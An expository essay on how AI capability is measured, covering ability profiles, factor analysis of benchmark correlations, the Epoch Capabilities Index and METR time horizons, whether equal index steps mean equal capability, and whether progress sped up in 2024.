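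However, the scores depend on the choice of questions. Suppose a system has a 73% chance of solving a level 4 logic question but knows almost no chemistry. If half of the level 4 logic questions also require level 3 chemistry and the system fails all of those, its success rate at level 4 drops to about 37%. Its logic score would probably be below 4, even though its logic is as good as before. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how demands are correlated in the battery. Questions that demand only one ability would solve the problem, but they are rare.

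The list of abilities is also a human choice. Zhou and colleagues leave out working memory and processing speed, which they consider uninformative for AI. Hendrycks and colleagues give those two abilities a fifth of their total score, and Prunty and colleagues include working memory. The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, introduced in 2025, divide abilities differently. Experts rate the current state of AI on five-level scales in nine domains, including language, creativity, vision and robotics. The ratings depend on the experts' judgement rather than on a particular set of test questions, and they describe AI in general instead of giving each model a profile.

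Using a model as the rater may look circular, particularly since GPT-4o was both the rater and one of the 15 models tested. GPT-4o's results were the easiest to predict, but this was also true with the two methods that didn't use its ratings, so it isn't evidence of bias. Prunty and colleagues add that the rater only applies rubrics written by people. The stronger objection is that raters can disagree. In their study, GPT-4o tended to give higher ratings for cognitive flexibility and Gemini for factual memory. They averaged the two, but a third rater could shift the scale again.

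The levels may not be equally spaced. The published version of ADeLe ties each level to the size of the crowd needed for a 95% chance that at least one person can answer correctly, and that size grows tenfold with each level. Taken literally, this means that about 26% of people could answer a level 1 question and only 0.3% could answer a level 3 question. But the knowledge rubrics describe level 3 as high-school knowledge, which surely more than 0.3% of people have.

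Prunty and colleagues assume that each level is about 2.7 times as difficult as the one before. They could try to estimate the spacing from the combined results of many systems, but then the scale would depend on which systems they included.

### Comparing two profiles

Unlike a single score, a profile can show why a system fails, but it often doesn't show which of two systems is more capable. R is better at logic and C is better at chemistry, so their ranking depends on how much weight each ability gets, just as it depends on the weights when systems are scored by kind of task.

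Profiles with 18 scores make this problem common. Someone with a single task in mind can avoid it, because the task's demands show which abilities matter.

Even calling R and C equal on average assumes that one level of logic equals one level of chemistry. Zhou and colleagues treat their scales as comparable in this way, but Prunty and colleagues do not. On the scales Prunty and colleagues use, level 4 means a high demand for each ability, but not necessarily the same amount.

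## How much of the difference between models one number captures

An ability profile with 18 scores is more useful than one number only if the scores vary separately. If every model that improved in logic improved just as much in chemistry and coding, one number would describe the models equally well. Researchers check this by measuring how results on different benchmarks correlate across many models.

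### Correlated benchmarks

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if the scores rise together exactly along a straight line, 0 if they have no straight-line relationship, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance (the average squared distance from the mean) in one set of scores that the other explains. Two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.8 therefore share 64% of their variance.

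Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, much as people do. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between twelve tests taken by 591 models. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), Zhu found an average correlation of 0.79 between twelve benchmarks on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, and every pair was positively correlated.

### Principal components

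Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. The scores first go onto a common scale, so that each benchmark has a variance of 1 and n benchmarks have a total variance of n. If every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation r, the best weights are equal, and the first component's share of the total variance is

share = (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

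For twelve benchmarks with a correlation of 0.79, this gives 81%. The correlations in Zhu's data aren't all equal, but the actual share is close, at 79.4%. So finding that one component explains about 80% of the variance adds little to finding that the benchmarks correlate at about 0.8.

The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variance without correlating with the first. Since the first is close to a plain average, the second has to give some benchmarks positive weights and others negative weights.

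When Epoch AI ran this kind of analysis on its own collection of results, it nicknamed the second component "Claudiness", after the models that scored highest on it. Models with high Claudiness do better on agentic tasks than their general level suggests, and worse on images and mathematics. The errors of Epoch AI's one-number fit follow a similar pattern. Suppose a coding benchmark has a weight of 0.3 on Claudiness and an image benchmark has a weight of −0.3. If two models had the same general level but Claudiness of 1 and −1, the first would score 0.6 higher on coding and 0.6 lower on images, so their averages across the two benchmarks would be equal.

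### How many factors to keep

Principal components treat all variance alike, including the quirks and noise of a single benchmark. Factor analysis tries to separate those quirks from what benchmarks have in common. With one factor, its equation is

score = loading × factor + specific part

If a benchmark has a loading of 0.9, the factor explains 0.9² = 81% of its variance, and its specific part explains the other 19%. If another benchmark has a loading of 0.8, the two should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. When there are several factors, each benchmark has a loading on each factor.

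A factor's "share of variance" can mean its share of the total variance or its share of the common variance, which is the part that the extracted factors explain together. Zhu extracted three factors, whose squared loadings add up to 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32. The largest has 74.5% of the common variance but only 65% of the total variance of 12. If Zhu had extracted only one factor, it would have had 100% of the common variance by definition. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, report 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. That is a share of the total variance, so it corresponds to Zhu's 65% rather than the 74.5%.

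Researchers use several rules to decide how many components to keep. A component's eigenvalue is its variance, so a component with an eigenvalue of 1 carries as much variance as one benchmark. The Kaiser rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. Parallel analysis generates many tables of random numbers, each the same size as the real table, and keeps a component only if its eigenvalue is higher than 95% of the random eigenvalues in the same position. In Zhu's table of 96 model configurations and twelve benchmarks, the largest eigenvalue is 9.53, against a random threshold of 1.79. The second largest is 0.91, against 1.57, so both rules keep one component.

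The number of factors found varies with the data and the rule used to choose it. Zhu reports that Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023 among 29 models on 27 tasks, and that Maimon and colleagues found eight in 2026 among 60 models on 44 benchmarks. Even in Zhu's data, a criterion that balances fit against complexity gives four.

The number of factors found also depends on the number of models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) used parallel analysis and found five factors in the results of 4,395 models on 19 tasks. With that many models, the largest eigenvalue of a random table is only about 1.1, so parallel analysis can detect much smaller patterns than it can with 96 configurations. The one factor found among those 96 may therefore not be the only one, but any others are too small for this rule to detect.

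We can know how many factors there are without knowing what they are. Suppose coding ability and science ability have equal variance and correlate at 0.7. We can describe a model by those two abilities, say 2 for coding and 1 for science, or by their average, 1.5, and half their difference, 0.5. The first description has two related abilities of equal standing, while the second has a general factor that accounts for 85% of the variance. Both predict exactly the same scores, so we can't tell from test results which is right.

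### Adjusting for release date and size

Part of the correlation between benchmarks comes from general progress over time, as it does between METR's horizons and Ho and colleagues' scale. To remove this effect, a researcher can predict each benchmark's scores from release date and analyse what is left over, called the residuals. If two benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.79 and each correlates with release date at 0.7, the correlation of their residuals is

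(0.79 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0.59

If shared growth were the only connection between them, their original correlation would have been 0.49, and the adjustment would have reduced it to zero.

In Zhu's data, release date explains about half the variance of the first factor (R² = 0.505). Adjusting for release date lowers the factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 percentage points. The 95% interval for the change runs from a drop of 32.7 points to a rise of 5.3, so the adjustment may have made no difference. Zhu had set a threshold of 15 points before the analysis and reports that the drop missed it.

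The share of the difference between models that one number captures is unstable in samples this small. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each base model, leaving 89, the share was 90.2% before the adjustment and fell by 24.1 points after it. Among 58 configurations with known training compute, adjusting for date lowered the share by 16.5 points, but adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3 points.

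The growth that an adjusted figure removes includes real progress, so the adjusted figure isn't simply a correction of the original. The original share is more relevant to someone charting several years of AI, while the adjusted share is more relevant to a buyer choosing between models released this autumn.

Kearns adjusted for model size instead, using the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. His data come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. The 19 tasks are parts of BIG-Bench Hard, such as answering questions about a table of penguins or tracking objects as people swap them. Adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size is only part of the explanation. Parameter counts leave out much of what makes models better, including the amount and quality of their training data, and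 adjusting for these too might have lowered the correlation further.

Kearns goes further and calls the general factor illusory. In his standard analysis, one dominant factor explained 72% of the common variance. In his preferred analysis, which adjusts for model size, two large factors explained 41% and 36%. But the preferred analysis also applies a logistic transformation to the scores. When he used the transformation without adjusting for size, the two largest factors explained 41% and 37%, so the transformation removed the dominant factor, not the size adjustment. In Zhu's data, a similar transformation had the opposite effect and raised the first factor's share to 91.8%.

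### Why a large share doesn't settle a ranking

Suppose each model's score in a task family is the sum of a general part and a part specific to that family. Across models, the general part has a standard deviation of 10 and the family-specific part has a standard deviation of 3. Their variances are 100 and 9, so the general part accounts for 100/109, or about 92%, of the variance in scores.

If two models are 2 points apart in general capability, their gap in a given family is 2 points plus the difference between their family parts. That difference has a standard deviation of √(9 + 9), or about 4.2. If the family parts follow a bell curve, the generally weaker model scores higher in that family about 32% of the time.

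| Gap in general capability | Chance that the weaker model leads in a given family |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41% |
| 2 | 32% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 10 | 1% |

For two models picked at random from the whole range, the chance is only about 9%. The general number works well for distinguishing strong models from weak ones, but people mostly need to compare close rivals. A model with a 2-point general lead would be ahead in all of five unrelated families only about 15% of the time.

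The share also depends on which models are in the table. If we keep the family parts as they are and change only the spread of general capability, we get:

| Standard deviation of general capability | General share of variance |
|---|---|
| 20 | 98% |
| 10 | 92% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 1 | 10% |

Adding old, weak models to a study can move it up this table without making any model less specialised. A study of only the leading models is near the bottom. So if one number captures a high share of the differences in a sample that runs from tiny models to the frontier, that is weak evidence that one number can rank frontier models.

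### Six structures for one leaderboard

There are other options besides one factor and several unrelated factors. In *AI Cartography* (2026), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues compared six structures, using answers from more than 4,000 models to questions from six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They fitted each structure to many random selections of questions and tested it on answers they had held back.

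| Structure | Error in fitted correlations (lower is better) | Accuracy on held-back answers (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Benchmark factors that depend on a general factor | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Benchmark factors that correlate freely | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
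| A general factor plus correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Accuracy here means how often a correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than a wrong one, as in the tests of ADeLe. One general factor predicts answers with an accuracy of 0.90, most of the way from guessing to the best result. Separate factors predict individual answers very well but misrepresent how the benchmarks are related. The most flexible structure fits the correlations between benchmarks best but predicts new answers badly, which suggests that it also fitted noise.

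Hardy and colleagues chose a bifactor model, which has a general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors. It does well in both columns, but the benchmark factors are hard to interpret. When they assigned questions to benchmarks at random, flexible structures could still fit well, so the benchmark names only partly indicate what the questions share beyond the general factor.

The general factor rose strongly and consistently with model size. Most of the benchmark factors hardly changed with size, but the one for MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, did. Models tuned to follow instructions scored much higher on the factor for IFEval, an instruction-following test. They tended to score lower on the factor for MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories, although that effect was much less stable.

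Ranking the models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard average gave a similar overall order, with a rank correlation of 0.86. The order changed much more at the top, where only one of the roughly 40 models in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed there, although about 90% of models stayed within the top tenth. Some of this reshuffling is unrelated to specialisation, because the fit also accounts for a model's size, its tuning and who submitted it. But the rank-swap example would lead us to expect reshuffling at the top, since the models there are close together.

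### Predicting tests that the model hasn't taken

If one number captured everything that benchmarks share, extra factors wouldn't help predict scores on a new benchmark. Zhu tested this with four "economic" benchmarks meant to resemble paid work: GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. They include professional assignments, command-line tasks and customer-service work.

Parallel analysis doesn't support giving these benchmarks a factor of their own. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one. This is weak evidence for a separate economic ability, because AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that penalises made-up answers, also loaded mainly on that factor, and the three factors were strongly correlated.

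A prediction test gave a different result. Zhu left out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their plain average or three factor scores. Each fit excluded the configurations whose scores it was used to predict.

| Prediction from the other eleven benchmarks | Typical error, in standard deviations | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.474 | 0.77 |
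| Three factors | 0.433 | 0.81 |

The three factors reduced the average squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055. Four factors reduced it by 0.058. The gain on the other eight benchmarks averaged 0.048, so the improvement isn't limited to economic work. The set of scores evidently contains some information that their average loses, but not much, because the average already explains 77% of the variance.

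The result also depends on the prediction method. The gain appears with two kinds of linear regression, but two methods based on decision trees did worse with three factors than with the average, by 0.23 and 0.18. The linear result is more credible because the tree methods were less accurate even with the average alone, and 96 configurations are few for such flexible methods. Still, a single index with better weights might have achieved part of the gain, because the average counts all eleven benchmarks equally, while the regression can weight the three factors differently for each benchmark it predicts.

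The two tests require different amounts of evidence. A pattern counts as a factor only if it is larger than the patterns in random data, but even a small pattern can improve a prediction. Zhu therefore recommends that designers who claim a benchmark measures something new report both tests.

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, tried prediction on a larger scale. They ran 65 models on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. Their equation extends the logistic success curve:

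P(success) = σ(α(g + k₁a₁ + k₂a₂ + k₃a₃ − d))

Here g is the model's general ability, the a's are three further abilities, the k's are how much the question relies on each of them, d is the question's difficulty and α is its slope. This is a multidimensional item response theory model. Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another because the equation adds them together.

Krumdick and colleagues estimated the questions' values from 55 models and tested the method on the other ten, repeating this with 20 random splits. For each new model, a program chose the most informative question, updated its estimates from the answer, then chose again. After 16 questions, it predicted the model's scores on 112 tasks it had not sampled, with an average error below 7 percentage points. After 128 questions, the error was below 6 percentage points.

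Most of this early success seems to come from general ability. When the program chose all its questions in advance, a version with one ability did about as well as the version with several for up to 32 questions, and the extra abilities helped only after that. They helped more when the program chose questions one at a time. The models ranged from very small ones to large commercial systems, which makes general ability more useful for prediction than it would be among models of similar ability. The main analysis also leaves out reasoning models, which now lead most rankings. An error of 6 or 7 points is good for so few questions, but it is too large to rank two models whose scores on a task differ by 3 points.

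### People and models on one axis

One number fits benchmark results least well when the test-takers include people as well as models. Most people get nearly everything right on the ARC-AGI puzzles and do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models do the opposite. One number can't reproduce both results, because it puts the test-takers in the same order on every benchmark.

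In 2026, researchers added nine groups of people to a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, from average adults to committees of experts. To fit everyone on one axis, they had to drop eight benchmarks that people find easy. They then restored those benchmarks and gave each test-taker four abilities instead of one. By late August, the best models compared with people as follows:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
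|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other abstract puzzles | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Below people, but no leading model has taken the main tests |

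The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than the one-axis version. This is good evidence that describing people and models takes more than one axis, but weaker evidence for these particular four. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the average test-taker had about six scores. Without added assumptions, repeated runs of the fit found different axes. The researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new model in a series probably improves on the last. All ten runs then agreed on the axes, but four of the runs still placed the groups of people differently.

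The benchmarks that define the legacy axis most clearly have no results from models released after mid-2024. They may group together mainly because people stopped using them at about the same time, so the axis may not represent an ability.

Haznitrama and colleagues also found that people and models struggle with different parts of the same task. In one test, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and has to avoid reopening boxes already found empty. Eleven people made some mistakes when working from memory but scored 98% when they could see their earlier moves. The models always had the full history, yet several scored close to zero on the hard version with images. Across all the test conditions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored lower in roughly the same conditions as people did. The other eight models showed no such pattern or tended towards the opposite one. A single difficulty scale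 for people and models would therefore rank many of these tasks wrongly for most of the models.

### Where the general factor comes from

The general factor could reflect a real common ability, shared growth in scale and training, or benchmarks that resemble one another. These explanations are compatible, but they make different predictions.

Shared growth probably explains part of the general factor, because correlations are weaker among models of the same age and size. But they don't vanish. Kearns' average correlation was still 0.48 after adjusting for size, and the first factor in Zhu's data still accounted for more than half of the common variance after adjusting for date. The remainder could still include growth that neither date nor parameter count measures, such as better training data.

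If the benchmarks merely resemble one another, very different tests should correlate weakly with them. Haznitrama and colleagues interpret their 75% factor partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Their three neuropsychological tests give mixed evidence. The combined score correlates at 0.86 with a model's average on standard benchmarks, but a visual pattern puzzle correlates with that average at only 0.09. Both figures are uncertain because they come from ten models or fewer. Krumdick and colleagues' accurate predictions don't show whether the benchmarks merely resemble one another either, because most of their new tasks are of familiar kinds, such as multiple-choice, mathematics and coding questions.

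A common ability would explain why models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, but correlations alone can't establish that it exists. Suppose there were 100 small, unrelated skills and each benchmark drew on 80 of them at random. Two benchmarks would then share about 64 skills and correlate at about 64/80 = 0.8, almost exactly the average in Zhu's data, even without a general ability.

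Experiments could separate these explanations better than another factor analysis. If extra training in mathematics also improved a model's translation and image handling, that would be evidence for a common ability. If it improved only mathematics, the correlations would be due more to laboratories improving many skills at once. The correlations could then weaken once laboratories began to specialise, and an index fitted to current models would predict the performance of later ones less well.

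## Whether equal steps in the number are equal steps in capability

Test results can't show whether a chart should use models' capability values or the exponentials of those values, and the choice can turn steady progress into rapid acceleration. Taking logarithms instead can turn it into a slowdown, as with these three models, released a year apart:

| Scale | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Gains | Progress |
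|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, then 1 | steady |
| e to the power of the value | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20.1 | 4.7, then 12.7 | speeding up |
| Logarithm of the value | 0 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 0.69, then 0.41 | slowing down |

Model 3 is the most capable on every scale, so a claim about which model is better requires only the models' order. Claiming that progress is speeding up, or that one release was a bigger improvement than another, involves comparing gaps. That requires an interval scale, on which equal steps in the number are equal steps in capability.

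Some claims about speed only require a scale that ranks models in the right order. If one laboratory took 18 months to get from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's and another took 12, the second was faster over that stretch on any such scale. We can also say how many months a laboratory is behind the leader by finding when the leader first reached the laboratory's current score. But the leading models pass each level only once, so this method can't show whether their progress is speeding up.

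In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) argues that no existing measure of AI has an interval scale, on which equal steps in the number would be equal steps in capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises in a fairly straight line, while METR's time horizons curve sharply upwards, but Lewis considers these two popular charts essentially the same picture with different vertical axes. A conversion from Epoch AI supports this. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, so steady growth in the index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

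### The curve that sets the spacing

The spacing of the index comes from its link function, the curve that turns the gap between capability and difficulty into an expected score. Suppose three models score 50%, 73% and 95% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. On the logistic curve, their capabilities are 0, 1 and 2.9 units above the benchmark's difficulty, so the second gain is nearly twice the first. If the curve were a straight line, the two gains would be almost equal, because the scores rise by 23 and 22 percentage points.

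The two curves fit the benchmark scores of Ho and colleagues about equally well, so those scores give no reason to prefer either spacing. More data can sometimes show which curve fits better. Chess ratings once assumed a bell curve, but the logistic curve replaced it because weaker players won more often than the bell curve predicted. Results near 0% and 100% could similarly help distinguish the curves for AI benchmarks, but Lewis thinks they are too noisy.

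He doesn't think the choice of curve changes the overall picture much. The index values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so a chart of ranks, which contains no information about spacing, looks similar. But ranks are a poor measure of the speed of progress. The top rank rises by one if a laboratory releases a single much better model, but by 100 if it releases the same improvement in 100 small steps.

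The index depends on which benchmarks people build, although it doesn't count releases in this way. People build benchmarks to distinguish current models. Lewis worries that a change in the benchmarks could look like a change in the models. The fit can separate the two only under the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from its position and slope.

### Equal units of answering questions

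The Rasch model uses a one-parameter logistic curve with the same slope for every question, so one more unit of capability multiplies the odds of success on any question by about 2.7, whether an AI model starts at 0 or at 5. Equal steps therefore have a definite meaning. "Twice as strong" can also have a definite meaning if strength means the odds of success. A model that solves half the questions of a given difficulty has odds of 1:1, twice the 1:2 odds of a model that solves a third of them.

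The Epoch index allows benchmarks to have different slopes, so a one-point gain doesn't multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every benchmark. With the slopes given earlier, a 10-point gain multiplies the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI. Lewis criticizes the index for this. The problem is fairly mild, because if the curves fit, a 10-point gain still changes the log-odds twice as much as a 5-point gain on any given benchmark.

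His stronger objection applies even to a perfect Rasch scale, because its equal units measure success at answering questions, not the ability behind the answers. In one of his examples, Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An interviewer who can reliably detect a 1% difference will almost always choose Alice, so her rating will be much higher than Bob's. An interviewer who can detect only differences of 50% or more will choose her slightly more often than Bob, so their ratings will be close. Alice's advantage in productivity is the same in both cases.

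A tester can avoid assuming a particular curve by using Mokken scaling, which requires only that the chance of success never falls as capability rises. This assumption is much easier to believe, but it fixes only the order of the models, not the distances between them. Suppose three models have capabilities of 0, 1 and 2. If we changed these to 0, 1 and 10 and redrew each question's curve to match, every prediction would stay the same.

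The psychologist Joel Michell raised a more basic objection to human testing, which Lewis applies to AI. Testers' equations treat mental abilities as quantities without establishing that they are. Michell also pointed out that perfectly sharp questions would destroy the interval scale's equal units, which is strange if the scale measures a real quantity. Suppose each of ten questions has an exact threshold, so that every test-taker above it succeeds and every one below it fails. The results would then show who is ahead, but not how far apart the thresholds are.

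Lewis suggests a possible answer, which is that smooth curves may be a better measurement because a question that a model solves 70% of the time gives more information than one it always solves. But this works only if the uncertainty is part of the ability itself and isn't just noise. That looks doubtful for AI agents, because repeated runs of the same METR task usually all succeed or all fail.

### The case for a linear index

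Epoch AI's documentation, by contrast, describes the index as linear and says that a change in its slope indicates faster or slower progress. It adds that some things people care about, such as time horizons, are not linear in the index.

It is reasonable to treat equal steps in the number as equal in terms of log-odds. Epoch AI's suggestion that equal gains should be equally "impressive" is harder to defend. When Ho and colleagues included older models, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found the later step less impressive. They suggest that people noticed it less because there were more notable releases in between, or that the estimates for early models are unreliable. Lewis replies that the scale gave no reason to expect its gaps to match people's impressions. Impressions are weak evidence about capability, but they are the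 obvious evidence to use here because Epoch AI's suggestion is about what is impressive.

Few comments on *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* defend the idea that one scale is uniquely correct. One commenter says that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with Lewis. Another argues, as Lewis does, that linear progress on the index and exponential progress in time horizons are the same thing in different units.

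Another reply questions the comparison with temperature. Even on the Kelvin scale, someone could argue that going from 10 to 100 is as large a change as going from 100 to 1,000. Engineers choose measurements that help them predict the outcomes they need, and keep checking that the predictions work. By that standard, the index can be useful even if its spacing isn't the only correct one. But even if it predicts benchmark scores well, a steeper line may not mean faster progress in anything else.

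### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the rate of progress by fitting two joined straight lines to the capabilities of the leading models over time. They estimated the point where the lines meet as part of the fit, which placed it in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 units a year afterward. The later rate is about 1.95 times the earlier one, just below the doubling they had set as their threshold for detecting an acceleration.

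Ho and colleagues also tested the procedure on simulated data. When progress doubled in speed, the procedure usually detected the change within two or three months at moderate noise levels. But when there was no change, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. With a 38% false-positive rate, a detection would raise the probability of an acceleration from 50% to only 72%, even if the procedure never missed a real one. They recommend using the procedure to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

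Epoch AI says that a real acceleration may be more gradual than a single break. A suitable stretch of the scale can turn a gradual acceleration into a straight line. But if the rate of progress doubles at one moment, it doubles on every smooth scale, because stretching the scale multiplies the rates just before and just after that moment by the same factor. A sharp break could therefore be a measurement effect only if the scale itself changes abruptly at about that level of capability.

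Lewis thinks the index may have started to measure more of what new models were especially good at. In 2024, companies began releasing reasoning models, and testers began publishing many more benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. If progress in reasoning doubled from 1 to 2 units a year while progress in everything else stayed at 1, an average with 20% of its weight on reasoning would rise by 1.2 units a year, and one with 80% would rise by 1.8. The improvement in reasoning would be real, but the size of the overall acceleration would depend on the weights.

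As evidence, Lewis points out that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have about 1.5 times the average slope of earlier ones, so they separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. Without the fit's penalty for extreme values, the ratio is about 2.

The equation has a slope for each benchmark, so steeper benchmarks don't create an acceleration by themselves. But if the fit underestimates the new slopes, some of the faster rise in scores shows up as a faster rise in capability. Suppose the new slopes are twice the old ones but the fit makes them only 1.5 times as steep. Steady progress would then appear to speed up by a factor of 2/1.5, or about 1.3. On this rough calculation, underestimated slopes could explain part of the 1.95, but probably not all of it.

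Lewis acknowledges other explanations for the slopes. The benchmarks may really have become sharper, in which case the fit correctly accounts for the change. Or older benchmarks may look flatter because most of the models tested are recent and score near the top.

### Checks on the acceleration

Epoch AI compared the index with three other measures, and Lewis argues that his explanation fits all of them:

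| Measure | Faster progress from 2024? | Lewis's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | No | It is a single benchmark with a fairly low slope, so the test didn't change. |
| Mathematics benchmarks | Yes | Only MATH Level 5 predates 2024, and its slope is 30–40% lower than those of the others. |
| METR's time horizons | Yes | Progress moved from short tasks to a different set of longer ones. |

Lewis suspects that the index and METR's horizons have the same flaw, which would weaken their agreement as evidence of a real acceleration, even though they use different methods. The doubling time of METR's horizons seemed to fall from seven months to four in 2024, which would make growth about 1.75 times as fast. About a quarter of METR's tasks are very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer tasks from the HCAST collection. Scores began rising faster at around 25%, by which point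 models had solved most of the short tasks.

Longer tasks should separate models more sharply if they require many steps in a row. Raising the chance of success at each step from 98% to 99% hardly changes the result on a one-step task, but it raises the chance of completing 50 steps from 36% to 61%.

Lewis also describes an odd result for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. Changing all the model's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its 50% horizon by about 25%. The better results on short tasks make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. This is good evidence that one curve doesn't fit both short and long tasks well. It is weaker evidence about the acceleration, because the horizon is measured in human working time, and a set of tasks that produces a steeper curve doesn't by itself change the task length at which a model succeeds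 half the time.

Researchers could test his explanation directly by simulating models that improve at a constant rate, giving them benchmarks with the real release dates and slopes, and seeing how often the procedure finds an acceleration as large as 1.95. Ho and colleagues' simulations don't test this, because their simulated benchmarks become harder at a steady rate.

It would also help to run models from before and after April 2024 on the same benchmarks, covering a wide range of difficulty, and fit the older and newer benchmarks separately. If progress accelerated in all areas, both fits should show it. If the acceleration appears only when the two groups of benchmarks are combined, combining them probably produced it. If it appears only on reasoning benchmarks, then progress in reasoning accelerated, and the claim about capability in general depends on how much weight reasoning gets.

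Lewis didn't try separate fits, because removing benchmarks would leave so little data that a real acceleration might not show up. Testing older models on more benchmarks would reduce this problem, if those models are still available and don't score close to zero.

### Time horizons as amounts of capability

METR's horizons are measured in time, which has a true zero, but they may not be proportional to capability. Lewis tests this with two successive Claude models, Opus 4.5, which has a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, which has one of 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, the 426-minute gain between them would be larger than all the progress before it, from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

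This is hard to believe of one version update. Measured in doublings, the comparison looks very different:

| Unit | GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | about 290 | 426 |
| Doublings | about 6.4 | 1.3 |

(GPT-4's horizon here is METR's January estimate of 3.5 minutes.)

The gain in minutes is partly noise, because estimates near the top of METR's suite are uncertain. At 80% reliability, the gain is only about 40% of all earlier progress. But the problem doesn't depend on one unusual model, because whenever a quantity doubles at a constant rate, its latest doubling adds as much as everything before it. Adding a constant to the horizons or multiplying them by a constant doesn't change the relative size of the gaps, so neither solves the problem.

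Lewis suggests that a steady improvement in ability produces exponential growth in horizons because each additional unit of difficulty multiplies the time a person needs. Studies of human response times support this, since times tend to vary by multiples and more able people are faster by a roughly constant factor. On METR's tasks, a model's horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6 percentage points in its total score.

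This is a plausible reason to use the logarithm of the horizon, but it doesn't prove that the logarithm is the true scale. Someone could reply that time is what matters and that our intuitions compress large differences, as our eyes do with brightness. Lewis accepts that both scales are mathematically valid, but adds that anyone who treats exponential growth in the horizon as exponential growth in capability must also accept that a child who goes from multiplication tables to a doctorate becomes many thousands of times better at mathematics.

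### Anchoring the scale to money or labour

Temperature once had a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol don't expand in exactly the same way, so thermometers made with them give different readings between their fixed points. Scientists eventually settled on a scale by improving their instruments and their theory of heat together. AI has no comparable theory, but a tester could use units of something people already measure, such as hours of work saved.

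Suppose a company saves 100 hours a month with a model that scores 150 on the Epoch index, 300 hours with one that scores 160, and 350 hours with one that scores 170. The first 10-point gain saves another 200 hours a month and the second saves another 50. Each hour saved is the same amount, but hours saved measure the models' usefulness only for this company's work. For an autopilot, going from 99% to 99.9% reliability may matter more than all the earlier gains. For scientific discovery, going from never succeeding to succeeding 1% of the time might matter most.

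Labour saved also depends on how people use a model. Lewis notes that as time horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, the effect METR measured on software engineers' productivity went from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats about the later figure. Revenue is easier to measure, but it depends on prices, competition and the number of customers. One commenter on the essay points out that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its current rate, it would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years. Lewis still considers economic measures the least bad option, because people know why a change in employment or income matters.

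Prices could also connect capability to money. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures how quickly the price of a given level of AI capability falls. The simplest method follows each model's own price from month to month. From January 2025 to July 2026, this gives a fall of only 0.07 a year in the logarithm of the price per token (a short piece of text). But this method misses most of the improvement, because new models tend to launch at prices close to those of the models they surpass.

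Zhu therefore estimates how price varies with capability among the models on sale, then adjusts the price trend for the rise in capability. The average posted price rose by 0.07 a year in logs. Adjusting for capability subtracts about 0.58, which leaves a fall of 0.51, or about 40% a year. The 95% interval for the fall in logs is wide, from 0.11 to 0.89.

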